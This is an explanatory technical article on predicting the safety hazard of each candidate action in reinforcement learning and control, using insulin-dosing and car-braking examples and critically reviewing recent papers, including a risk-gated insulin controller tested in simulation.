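# Predicting the Safety Hazard of Each Candidate Action in Learned Control and Reinforcement Learning

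## What an action's hazard is and why the state alone is not enough

Action-conditioned hazard prediction is a method used in automatic control and in reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by trial, error and reward. Before a machine acts, the controller estimates, for each available action, the probability that taking it now will lead to a safety violation within a set number of time steps, called the horizon. The violation might be a collision, a fall or a blood glucose level below 70 mg/dL. Many other methods compute state-only risk, a single estimate of the danger in the present situation, regardless of what the controller does next. This estimate can differ greatly from the hazard of a particular action.

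Suppose the glucose sensor of an insulin pump reads 110 mg/dL, a normal value. There is an even chance that the patient is digesting a meal, which the pump cannot detect. The pump can give 0, 1 or 3 units of insulin. Insulin lowers glucose and a meal raises it, so the same dose is much more dangerous on an empty stomach.

| Dose | Chance of low glucose with a meal | Chance without a meal | Average of the two | How often the pump gives this dose |
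|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0% | 2% | 1% | 60% |
| 1 unit | 1% | 15% | 8% | 30% |
| 3 units | 5% | 55% | 30% | 10% |

The fourth column holds the action-conditioned hazards. The state-only risk is their average, weighted by how often the pump gives each dose: 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 30% = 6%. If the safety limit is 10%, the state-only risk is under it, yet one time in ten the pump gives a dose with a 30% chance of harm. Checking each dose's hazard against the same limit would block that dose and allow the other two. If the pump gave 1 unit whenever it would have given 3, the overall risk would drop from 6% to 3.8%.

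The state-only number can also overstate an action's risk. A more aggressive pump might give the three doses 10, 30 and 60% of the time. For the same patient and reading, the state-only risk is now 20.5%, which sets off the alarm. The alarm applies to every dose, including no insulin, which carries a 1% risk. The state-only number depends on how often the pump gives each dose as much as on the patient's condition.

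A better sensor would not show which dose to avoid. Even if it were certain that there was no meal, the pump's original dosing policy would give a state-only risk of 11.2%, which is enough for an alarm but doesn't distinguish between doses. The hazards in the third column do distinguish between them, since 0 units is fine and 1 unit now exceeds the limit along with 3. Better sensing reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition, but the pump still needs a hazard for each dose to compare them.

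### States, policies and beliefs

Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, which includes everything that affects what happens next, and the controller takes an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose that action, and the rule may be random, as the pump's is. The controller then receives a reward for doing its task well, such as keeping glucose in the target range. In safety work, it also receives a safety cost, often 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise. Keeping the cost separate matters because enough reward can outweigh a collision in a combined score.

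Reinforcement learning already has a standard quantity that depends on the action. The action-value function, written $Q$, is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Averaging $Q$ over the policy's choices gives the value of the state, just as averaging the hazards of the three doses gave the state-only risk. Many hazard predictors adapt $Q$ by replacing rewards with violations.

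In the glucose example the controller never has the state itself. Its measurements do not determine the true state, a condition known as partial observation. What it does have is a history $H_t$: all the observations it has received and the actions it has taken. From the history it can, in principle, work out a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible true states. The pump's belief was 50% meal, 50% no meal. With a horizon of $K$ steps, the hazard of an action is then

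$$h(a \mid H_t) = P(\text{violation within } K \text{ steps} \mid H_t,\ a_t = a)$$

and it equals the hazard in each possible state, weighted by the belief. The probability refers to what happens if the controller itself sets the dose. The share of past patients who went low after that dose can be quite different, because whoever chose their doses may have known about a meal that the records leave out.

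The history of readings can change a dose's hazard even when the current reading stays the same. Suppose the reading is still 110, but glucose has been climbing for the last few readings, and such a climb is nine times as likely with a meal as without one. The even odds become nine to one, so the belief in a meal rises to 90%. The hazard of 3 units, the largest dose, falls by two thirds to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, exactly at the limit.

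Maintaining an exact belief requires a model of how the hidden state evolves and how the sensor responds to it, and such models are often unavailable. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the hazard of each candidate action from recent history instead of maintaining a belief. They score actions separately because, as in the table, different insulin doses can carry very different risks of low glucose at the same sensor reading.

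### What a state-only score can and cannot do

Researchers mostly compare predictors using a few measures of detection. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the predictor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it wrongly flags as unsafe. Both depend on the threshold for flagging a case. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 means guessing.

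In the pump example, about 6 of every 100 such occasions end in low glucose, and 3 of those follow the largest dose. Blocking doses whose hazard is above the 10% limit therefore has a recall of 50%. Of the 94 occasions that end well, 7 involve the largest dose, so the false-alarm rate is about 7%. The hazards in the table have an AUROC of 0.82. Because they are exact and the remaining uncertainty is random, no predictor with the same information could do better. The state-only number is the same for all three doses, so its AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold flags either all of them or none.

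Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, ran this comparison on simulated robots that work from camera images. A violation was a collision or a crossing of a forbidden zone on the way to the goal. They generated 17 candidate plans for each observation and measured AUROC only among plans that shared an observation. They varied the risk network's input while keeping its size and training fixed. State features alone scored exactly 0.500, because they give every plan for the same observation the same score. Adding the planned actions raised AUROC only to 0.547 on a task of moving between two rooms and 0.527 on a task with a jointed arm, neither clearly better than guessing. When a learned model first predicted where each plan would lead, and the risk network scored those predictions, AUROC rose to 0.791 on both tasks.

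So giving the network the action as input does not guarantee a useful hazard estimate. The network also has to predict what the action leads to, which is hard for a multi-step plan near an obstacle. But the experiment used only 128 fitting states per task, and a network with more examples might have learned the connection between actions and their outcomes without a simulation.

Evidence from robot monitoring also seems to make a strong case for the action. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that scores the current camera image with a predictor that scores the robot's proposed action. The monitor is meant to catch failed tasks, which here take the place of violations. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Retraining the predictor with every action set to zero lowered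 its balanced accuracy on one set of simulated tasks from 0.764 to 0.603.

That drop probably overstates what the action contributes. The detector, which takes no action as input, reached 0.744 on the same tasks. Across the four combinations of robot policy and task set in simulation, the detector and predictor differed by at most 0.02, and the detector scored slightly higher in two of them.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. Suppose the data come from a fixed policy that always takes the same action in a given situation. Then for any predictor $f(x,a)$ that uses the situation $x$ and the action $a$, there is a state-only predictor $f(x,\pi(x))$ that fits the data equally well, where $\pi(x)$ is the action the policy would take. A robot monitor is close to this position because it judges only the action the policy proposes, and much about that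 action can already be predicted from the observation. A state-only score can therefore be a decent warning that a run is going wrong under a particular policy, but it can't help choose a different action.

When the data include a safe action and a failing action from the same state, a state-only predictor must give both the same failure probability, and the best it can choose is 50%. Its total loss on each such pair, under the usual logarithmic training loss, is at least $2\log 2$, about 1.39, regardless of network size or training time. A predictor that also uses the action can bring that loss towards zero.

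Xu and colleagues note that their argument does not show that a trained network will ignore the action when the data allow it, but they found something close to that in practice. One released robot model, which takes proposed actions as input, had an AUROC of 0.497 at telling successful from failing action sequences on a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They then altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and trained the model further on the results. AUROC rose to 0.743, though the false-alarm rate was 38%, compared with 31% for a model given the same amount of further training on the original data alone. The higher AUROC suggests that much of the problem was in the training data, which had rarely included what would have happened under a different action.

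### Where the idea came from

In early work on reinforcement learning, "risk" most often meant the variance of the return, or how much the total reward fluctuates from run to run. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) used the word for the probability of entering a fatal state. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) developed this into the definition on which much of the later work builds. It defines the risk of a policy as the probability that a controller following it enters an error state, and the task is to find a good policy whose risk stays below a limit set by the user. To let a standard algorithm learn this probability, the paper assigns a cost of 1 to entering an error state and 0 to everything else. The run ends at the error state, so the cost is incurred at most once and its expected total equals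 the probability of failure. This holds only without discounting, because a discount factor below 1 gives later failures less weight and the total then understates the risk. The paper also defines the risk of a state and an action together, where the controller takes the action once and follows the policy afterwards, so action-conditioned risk dates back to at least 2005. Geibel and Wysotzki tested their algorithm on a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, with inflows that varied at random.

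Later methods scored either states or actions. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schäfer et al., 2008) scored states with a safety function and used a backup policy to return the system from critical states to safe ones. Robot monitors that judge the current camera image also score states. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach et al., 2020) instead learned the failure probability of each state-action pair and removed actions above a threshold before the policy could choose them, which reduced the need for a separate recovery policy. Even a learner that scores actions has to crash a car or a helicopter repeatedly to learn the risk of crashing it, an older difficulty that *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) pointed out in Geibel and Wysotzki's method.

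### Three ways to obtain the number

The most straightforward way is direct prediction, in which a network takes the recent history and a candidate action as input and trains on records of whether a violation followed. Liu, Chen and colleagues do this for insulin doses, with a 24-minute history window, as part of a scheme they call risk-gated control. The method is fast, but the network has little training data for actions that are rare in the records.

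Recursion builds the estimate backwards from failures. Srinivasan and colleagues call their learned function a safety critic, and it satisfies

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. In words, the danger of an action now is the discounted danger of wherever it leads. The critic can learn about distant failures from single steps of experience, but it trains on its own later estimates, so an error in those spreads back to earlier states. Its output also depends on the policy that supplies $a'$.

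The remaining way is for the controller to simulate each candidate action with a learned world model, which predicts how observations change under given actions, and check the predicted futures for violations. Using this approach with risk networks tuned to each of five tasks, Deng and colleagues caught between 79 and 96% of hazardous plans, with false-alarm rates between 2 and 11%. Simulation makes the consequences of each action explicit, but it requires extra computation for every candidate, and the estimate will omit any hazard that the world model fails to predict.

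## Defining the event, the horizon and what happens after the action

All three methods estimate the hazard of action $a$, which has no definite value until we specify which event counts as a violation, how long to watch for it, how the controller behaves after the action, and whether to judge one action or a whole plan. Different choices can change the hazard of the same action from 0 to 1.

A car is travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle that blocks the road. It can brake at 8 m/s² and chooses a new action every 0.1 s. Stopping from speed $v$ with braking $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, here 625/16 = 39.1 m, so if the car brakes now, it stops with 0.9 m to spare. If it holds its speed for one step instead, it travels 2.5 m and has only 37.5 m left to stop in. A crash is then unavoidable, even though the chance of a crash during that 0.1 s was zero.

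Full braking from then on still helps. The car hits the obstacle at 5 m/s, 2.6 s after the decision, instead of at 25 m/s after 1.6 s if it never brakes.

| First 0.1 s | Afterwards | Crash within 0.1 s | Crash within 2 s | Crash within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Full braking | No | No | No |
| Hold speed | Full braking | No | No | Yes |
| Brake | Hold speed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hold speed | Hold speed | No | Yes | Yes |

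With a 2 s horizon, the two actions look equally safe if full braking follows and equally fatal otherwise. Their predicted hazards differ only when the horizon is 3 s and full braking follows.

### The event

So far the event has been binary: an indicator $V$ is 1 if a violation occurs within the horizon and 0 otherwise, and the hazard is $P(V=1 \mid H_t, a_t=a)$. This counts a bump at 5 m/s and a crash at 25 m/s as the same thing. A graded version replaces $V$ with a severity $C$ and estimates its average:

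$$\mathbb{E}\left[C \mid H_t,\ a_t=a\right]$$

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, made the cost of a collision proportional to the square of the speed, so that a drone or model car's early crashes would happen at low speed. This makes a 25 m/s crash 25 times as bad as a 5 m/s one. But a 25% chance of the slow crash has the same expected cost as a 1% chance of the fast one, so a limit on expected cost doesn't limit how often the car crashes. Liu and colleagues describe their predictor's output as the "likelihood or severity" of entering an unsafe region, but a threshold of 0.25 means something different for likelihood than for severity.

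Some violations depend on a sequence of states rather than a single one. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a set period exceeds a limit, and it therefore labels whole or partial trajectories as safe or unsafe. Deng and colleagues also judge the executed trajectory. They measure the deepest penetration into a forbidden area in one step, the total penetration and the longest run of consecutive collision steps, and they count a violation if any of these exceeds its bound. Their simulators stop a robot at a wall and let it slide along towards the goal, so a robot can keep driving into the wall without entering a forbidden area. They therefore check the commanded path as well as the robot's positions.

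### The horizon

Let $T$ be the number of steps until the first violation, or infinity if there is none. The hazard can then be written as

$$h_K(a \mid H_t) = P(T \le K \mid H_t,\ a_t=a)$$

where $K$ can be 1, some fixed number $H$, or infinity. A one-step hazard misses everything that the action makes inevitable but not immediate, as with the car. The theoretical appendix of Liu and colleagues defines risk as low glucose at the very next step, while their main text speaks of a short horizon. Their controller acts every three minutes and insulin takes much longer than that to work, so a literal one-step hazard would barely differ between doses.

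The horizon has to be long enough to reveal when a violation has become unavoidable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it isn't yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. (Researchers in medicine call similar states dead-ends.) They assume that a violation always follows within some number of steps, $H^*$, of entering such a state. A planner with a perfect model that looks $H^*$ steps ahead can then avoid irrecoverable states even though the designer only specified the violations. For a car, the planner never has to look further ahead than the time the car needs to stop, which here is 3.1 s, or 32 steps.

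Safety critics such as the one in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) discount later failures instead of using a fixed horizon. A crash that is certain to happen in $T$ steps then gets a score of $\gamma^T$. For the crash 26 steps ahead, that is 0.77 with $\gamma$ = 0.99 but only 0.06 with $\gamma$ = 0.9, so an action can get a low score from a heavily discounted critic even when a crash is certain.

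It might seem best to make the horizon as long as possible, but this makes the training labels noisier. Suppose an action adds a one-off risk $p$ and every later step carries an unrelated risk $q$. Then

$$h_K = 1-(1-p)(1-q)^K$$

and the gap between two actions with one-off risks $p_1$ and $p_2$ is $(p_1-p_2)(1-q)^K$, which shrinks as $K$ grows. Let one action have a one-off risk of 10% and the other none, with $q$ = 1%. Over 10 steps their hazards are 18.6% and 9.6%. Over 100 steps they are 67.1% and 63.4%, and most of the violations in the data have nothing to do with the action. Measuring the gap with the same relative precision now takes about 12 times as many records.

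The later risk $q$ also depends on how the controller behaves after the action. If more careful driving halves $q$ to 0.5%, the 100-step hazard of the harmless action falls from 63% to 39%, although the action hasn't changed. Labels collected under an old policy therefore go out of date faster when the horizon is long.

A short horizon also helps controllers that simulate the future with a learned model, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction and errors compound. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps on simulated walking and running robots and found 10 slightly better. This is weak evidence for any particular length, and the right one surely depends on how quickly the system can escape danger.

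### The continuation policy

Write $P^{\pi}$ for probabilities when the controller follows policy $\pi$ after the action. There are three common choices for that policy: the current one $\pi$, the safest possible one, and a fixed backup $\pi_b$. They give

$$h^{\pi}(a) = P^{\pi}(T \le K \mid H_t, a)$$

$$h^{\min}(a) = \inf_{\pi'} P^{\pi'}(T \le K \mid H_t, a)$$

$$h^{b}(a) = P^{\pi_b}(T \le K \mid H_t, a)$$

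where $\inf$ means the lowest value that any policy $\pi'$ can reach. Suppose the car's current policy lets go of the brake for good after the first step one time in five. Braking now has a hazard of 20% under that policy and 0 under the safest one. The current policy's hazard is the easiest to learn, because its results are in the data, but it changes whenever training changes the policy. The safest continuation gives a more stable number, which is also too low if the controller won't really act that safely. Under partial observation, the search for the safest policy must also cover only policies that use what the controller will observe. A policy that could see the patient's meals would make an insulin dose look safer than it is.

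In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) label an action a hazard unless a fixed backup policy, starting from the state the action leads to, can avoid every failure for $H$ steps and finish somewhere it can stay safe. These labels depend heavily on the backup. If the car's backup brakes at only 6 m/s², it needs 52 m to stop, so braking now becomes a hazard, as does holding speed. Still, the hazard under that backup is the relevant one when a shield hands control to it.

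A shield can't avoid the choice by looking only at what has happened so far. A limit on the total probability of failure covers every course that events might take, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out, while the shield sees only the one that occurs. They define both the lowest and the highest probability of ever reaching a bad state, with no time limit:

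$$V_{\min}(s) = \inf_{\pi} P^{\pi}(T<\infty \mid s), \qquad V_{\max}(s) = \sup_{\pi} P^{\pi}(T<\infty \mid s)$$

In experiments, shields that evaluated each action by its worst continuation were as restrictive as shields that allow no avoidable risk, while those that used the best continuation blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

### One action or a whole plan

A controller can also ask for the hazard of a complete sequence of actions:

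$$h(a_0,\dots,a_{K-1} \mid H_t) = P(T \le K \mid H_t,\ a_t=a_0,\ \dots,\ a_{t+K-1}=a_{K-1})$$

Kahn and colleagues' network estimates a plan's hazard from a camera image and the series of planned commands. Because the plan covers the whole horizon, the estimate requires no continuation policy. But most such controllers carry out only the first part of a plan, then replan from new observations. A crash predicted near the end of the plan may never happen, so the plan's hazard can overstate the danger of starting it.

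Deng and colleagues divide a plan into blocks of five steps, score each block and reject the plan if the highest score is above the threshold. The highest score can be much lower than the probability that the plan fails. If each of five blocks has an 8% risk of failure given that the earlier ones went well, the plan passes a 10% threshold even though its total risk is 34%. Their risk window is 25 steps on four of the five tasks. On the other task, where a robot pushes an object, the window is 5 steps, although the robot carries out 15 steps before planning again.

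### Recorded risk and imposed risk

Even with all four choices settled, an action's risk in the records can differ from the risk of imposing it. For example, a pump might learn how to dose the earlier patient, whose glucose reads 110 mg/dL, from the records of clinicians who gave either 1 or 3 units of insulin. Half of the patients in those records had just eaten, which the clinicians could see but nobody recorded. The clinicians gave 3 units to 90% of the patients who had just eaten and 10% of the others.

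| Dose | Recipients who had eaten | Low glucose in the records | Low glucose if the pump imposes the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% | 13.6% | 8% |
| 3 units | 90% | 10% | 30% |

The recorded risk of 3 units is 10%, as in the earlier case of climbing glucose, but now only the clinicians know who has probably eaten. If a pump gives 3 units to everyone with this reading, half of the group will not have eaten, and 30% of the whole group will go low. Ranking the two doses by their recorded risk also puts them in the wrong order.

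This is confounding: a hidden factor $u$, here the meal, affects both the choice of action and the outcome. Researchers in causal inference write $do(a)$ for an action that someone imposes regardless of the usual reasons for choosing it. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, set out the difference for rewards, and for violations it reads

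$$P(V \mid H_t, a) = \sum_u P(V \mid H_t, a, u)\,P(u \mid H_t, a)$$

$$P(V \mid H_t, do(a)) = \sum_u P(V \mid H_t, a, u)\,P(u \mid H_t)$$

Only the last factor differs, because the action is evidence about the meal in the records but not when the pump imposes the dose.

The two formulas can differ only if the recorded actions were chosen using relevant information that the predictor doesn't receive, so partial observation alone isn't enough. If a pump set doses using only its logged readings, and the predictor receives the same readings, the formulas agree. They can differ again if the predictor uses a shorter history than the pump did.

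More data doesn't help either. Half a million records of 3-unit doses would give an estimate within about a tenth of a percentage point of 10%, the risk in the records, when the true risk is 30%. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why with two imaginary worlds that produce identical records but have different best actions. For the pump, the first world is the one just described. In the second, meals don't matter and 3 units cause low glucose less often than 1 unit. Ruling out the second world takes knowledge of physiology that the records don't contain.

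Randomisation removes the confounding. If a coin flip determines the dose, half of those who get 3 units have eaten, and the recorded risk becomes 30%. But measuring that risk to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 randomised doses, and nearly 100 of those patients would develop low blood sugar. The survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues describes methods that combine small experiments with larger observational records.

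If someone did record the meals, the pump could calculate the risk separately for patients with and without a meal, then average the two using the overall share of meals. This method, called back-door adjustment, gives the correct 30% for 3 units. Often there is only a proxy, such as a food diary. Suppose the diary is right 80% of the time and the pump treats it as a perfect record of meals. The estimate for 3 units then rises from 10% to just 13.4%, which removes only a sixth of the error and barely puts it above the new estimate for 1 unit, 12.7%. da Costa Cunha and colleagues found a larger reduction in simulated problems, where conditioning on a proxy cut the average error in a policy's estimated value from 0.39 to 0.20. Some methods can correct for errors in the proxy, but they need strong assumptions about how it relates to the hidden factor.

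Sensitivity analysis asks how wrong the recorded risk could be. Suppose hidden information changes the probability of choosing 3 units by at most a factor $\Gamma$. With a recorded risk $r$, the imposed risk is then at most

$$\frac{\Gamma r}{1-r+\Gamma r}$$

For $r$ = 10%, the bound is 18% if $\Gamma$ is 2 and 50% if $\Gamma$ is 9, its true value in the example. The bound holds, but someone has to choose $\Gamma$ from knowledge of how clinicians decide. A pump with a 10% limit could deliver 3 units only if we assumed no confounding.

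Pace and colleagues try to avoid choosing $\Gamma$. They train several models that all fit the records but make different assumptions about the hidden factor, then lower the value of any action on which the models disagree. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with the patient's diabetes hidden, this disagreement grew with the strength of confounding and did not shrink with more data. They also used records of over 33,000 intensive-care stays, hid up to 14 patient variables from the learner, then used those variables to score the resulting policies. Hiding all 14 lowered the score of a standard method from 68.2 to 59.3. With the penalty for disagreement, the score was 62.2, a recovery of about a third of the loss. Part of the loss was unrecoverable because a policy can't adapt to variables it isn't given, such as a patient's age. With nothing hidden, the penalty made no clear difference. The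 approach seems useful for avoiding actions with uncertain effects, but it doesn't measure their true risk, and it can miss a hidden factor that none of its models represents.

### Actions that the records never contain

Suppose no clinician ever gave 6 units at a reading of 110. A network will still output a hazard for that dose, but only by extrapolating. This problem is separate from confounding, and da Costa Cunha and colleagues note that the two need different remedies. Adjusting for meals doesn't supply data on a dose that nobody tried. More records from the same clinicians won't contain that dose either, but records from clinicians with different dosing habits might.

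Rare actions are nearly as hard to assess. Without any confounding, it takes 29 recorded uses with no violation to show, at 95% confidence, that an action's risk is below 10%. Ten such uses show only that it is below 26%. Data from careful controllers makes this worse, because a good driver's records contain no case of holding speed 40 m from an obstacle, the action that the predictor must identify as fatal.

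A cautious controller can refuse any action with too few records, but this is safe only if the alternative is safe. It can also raise its risk estimate where several networks disagree, as Kahn and colleagues do for collisions. Basic knowledge of the system is sometimes more useful than either method. For example, more insulin can't make low glucose less likely, so if a smaller dose carries a 30% risk, 6 units must carry at least that much.

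## Predicting hazard directly from recent observations and actions

A pump can estimate a dose's risk by counting past outcomes only if the same situation recurs many times. Real readings rarely repeat exactly, so the simplest practical predictor is a classifier, a function that estimates the probability of a violation from similar cases. Its input is a summary of recent history plus one candidate action, and each training example has a label $y$, 1 if a violation followed and 0 if not. Training usually adjusts the classifier to reduce the logarithmic loss

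$$-y\log\hat\rho-(1-y)\log(1-\hat\rho)$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the predicted risk. With enough examples, $\hat\rho$ approaches the share of similar cases that ended in a violation, which is the right number only if there is no confounding. To compare actions, the controller runs the classifier once for each of them. It needs no model of the patient or robot.

Liu and colleagues built a complete controller around such a predictor and tested it on simulated insulin dosing and robot navigation.

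### How the controller chooses an action

The controller condenses the last $W$ steps into a short list of numbers, $o_t$, which stands in for the belief. For insulin, the list contains the current glucose reading, its trend, the previous dose and an estimate of how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. The default $W$ is 8 steps, or 24 minutes. The classifier then predicts the risk $\hat\rho(o_t,a)$ of each dose $a$.

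Risk alone can't select a dose, because giving no insulin would nearly always win. The controller therefore also has five critics, which are networks that each estimate the action value $Q$, the total future reward after a dose. It combines the highest estimate, $Q^+$, with the lowest, $Q^-$:

$$Q^{\text{gate}}(o_t,a)=(1-\hat\rho)\,Q^+(o_t,a)+\hat\rho\,Q^-(o_t,a)$$

The lowest estimate gets more weight as the predicted risk rises. The controller discards every action with a predicted risk above 0.25 and chooses the remaining action with the highest gated value. If every action exceeds this limit, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted risk.

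Here is one decision for the pump patient whose glucose reads 110 mg/dL. The risks are the hazards from the first example, and the critics' estimates are invented.

| Dose | Predicted risk | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Gated value | Passes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 1% | 6 | 5 | 5.99 | Yes |
| 1 unit | 8% | 8 | 5 | 7.76 | Yes |
| 3 units | 30% | 12 | 2 | 9.00 | No |

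The pump gives 1 unit. The gate lowers the value of 3 units from 12 to 9, but the pump would still choose that dose without the hard limit. If glucose were climbing instead, the risk of 3 units would be 10%, its gated value would be 11, and the pump would give it. If glucose were falling and the three risks were 30, 45 and 80%, all three options would exceed the limit, so the pump would fall back on the least risky one and give nothing.

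Predicted risk also enters training. The critics learn from the reward

$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\lambda\,\hat\rho(o_t,a_t)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This gives the controller some foresight that a short-horizon classifier lacks. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and a dose leads to ten later decisions with a predicted risk of 0.5 each. The penalties add up to 1, so the critics learn to value that dose about 1 point lower, even if its own predicted risk was small. But enough reward can outweigh the penalty, and any danger that the classifier misses is missing from the penalty too.

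### What the gate rewards

Rearranging the gated value makes its effect easier to follow:

$$Q^{\text{gate}}=Q^+-\hat\rho\,(Q^+-Q^-)$$

The deduction is the risk multiplied by the disagreement among the critics. If all five critics' estimates for 3 units were 12, the gated value would be 12 at any level of risk. The gate therefore can't replace the hard limit, which works even when the critics agree.

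The gate that Liu and colleagues present as a conservative adjustment lowers values relative to the highest critic estimate, but it still gives that estimate at least 75% of the weight for any action that passes the 0.25 limit. Suppose two doses both have a true value of 7 and a 10% risk. The critics' estimates range from 6.5 to 7.5 for a familiar dose and from 3 to 11 for a rarely used one. The gated values are 7.4 and 10.2, so the controller picks the dose it has less evidence about. This may speed up learning in a simulator, but it seems a poor rule for treating a patient.

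The method uses the highest and lowest estimates because the correct value probably lies between them. If the critics' errors are independent and each critic is equally likely to be too high or too low, all five err on the same side one time in 16. Critics that learn from the same data tend to share mistakes, so this probably happens more often.

Because the classifier learns from the controller's own experience, its overestimates of risk can persist. If it wrongly assigns a 40% risk to a safe dose, the controller avoids that dose whenever another passes the safety check, and so collects little evidence that could correct the mistake. The classifier does correct underestimates, but only after the controller has given the dangerous dose.

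### Results on simulated patients

The glucose experiment used Xie's *Simglucose* (2018), a Python version of the 2008 UVa/Padova diabetes simulator, with ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents. Each patient ate four meals a day at roughly fixed times, but the controller could not observe the meals. The controller chose a dose every 3 minutes. It trained on each patient for 30 simulated days, and Liu and colleagues then evaluated it on the same patient for the next 14.

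The main measure was time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The alternatives included PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Safe-PPO, a version for insulin dosing with added safety measures. PID is a traditional feedback formula based on the size, duration and rate of change of the glucose error. The belief planner maintains an explicit belief and plans from it.

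| Controller | Adults: in range | Adults: below 70 | Adults: above 180 | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: below 70 | Adolescents: above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 82.0% | 4.2% | 13.8% | 71.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 66.6% | 20.3% | 13.1% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 20.5% | 65.7% | 13.8% | 20.5% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 22.1% | 66.3% | 13.3% | 20.4% |
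| Belief planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 56.9% | 10.0% | 33.1% |

The risk-gated controller had the highest time in range in both groups. In adults, however, it caused more low glucose than PPO, the violation it was supposed to prevent. Adults spent about 60 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, compared with 32 under PPO and 27 under Safe-PPO. Their time above 180 mg/dL fell from 4.9 hours a day under PPO to 3.3. Some patients and doctors might accept that trade, but low glucose is the more immediate danger, so it is hard to call the adult result a safety improvement over PPO.

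The adolescent result is better. Time below 70 was lower than under PPO, and so was time above 180. It still came to 2.7 hours a day.

Liu and colleagues also rank the controllers by their average place on time in range, time below 70 and time above 180. The risk-gated controller ranks first in both groups. The average weights low and high glucose equally, and among adults the controller's first place on time in range offsets its fourth place out of seven on time below 70.

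The differences in time in range are small compared with the variation between patients. Among adults, the standard deviation was 12.0 points for the risk-gated controller and 16.9 for PPO. The 4.7-point difference between these two controllers would have a standard error of about 6.6 points if each had treated an independent group of ten patients. The risk-gated controller led PID by only 1.6 points. Because every controller treated the same ten patients, a patient-by-patient comparison could be more precise, but the paper gives only averages.

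The clearest gain was in speed. On a laptop, the adult runs took 144 s, compared with 1351 s for the belief planner and about 80 s for PPO and PID. A single decision took 4.4 ms, compared with 62 ms for the belief planner. Both are fast enough for an insulin controller with 3 minutes between decisions, so the extra speed would matter mainly on a much slower device or in a task that needs faster decisions.

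The belief planner did worse than PPO, probably because its model or its search was poor. With an accurate model and enough computation, planning from the full belief can't do worse on its own objective than planning from a 24-minute summary, so the result doesn't show that beliefs are unnecessary.

### How much of the gain comes from predicted risk

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.998 between predicted and realised risk. They calculated realised risk by putting the next glucose reading, instead of the predicted one, into the controller's own risk formula. The correlation therefore measures how well the controller predicts glucose 3 minutes ahead, not how well it predicts later harm to the patient. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an independent clinical test.

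Glucose is easy to predict over 3 minutes because it changes slowly. If readings have a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL and the change between consecutive readings has a standard deviation of 3 mg/dL, predicting that the next reading will equal the current one gives a correlation of 0.997. This prediction ignores the dose, so a correlation near 1 is no evidence that the classifier can tell a safe dose from a dangerous one. Testing that would require simulating several doses from the same moment and checking whether the riskier ones had higher scores.

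In the same analysis, the reported percentages are consistent with 960 decisions, the number that one patient needs in 48 hours. Predicted risk was above the 0.25 limit in 457 of these decisions, and realised risk in 473. The two were on opposite sides of the limit in 18 decisions. In 17 of those, predicted risk was below the limit and realised risk was above it, which is the dangerous kind of error.

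The 457 cases matter more because the controller had no acceptable dose in any of them, and they make up nearly half of its decisions. A realised risk exists only for a dose that the patient received, and the controller gives a dose above the limit only when no dose passes, so the fallback made these choices. One would expect this if the predicted risk barely varied between doses, as a 3-minute horizon would suggest. The limit would then allow or refuse all doses together, much as a state-only alarm does.

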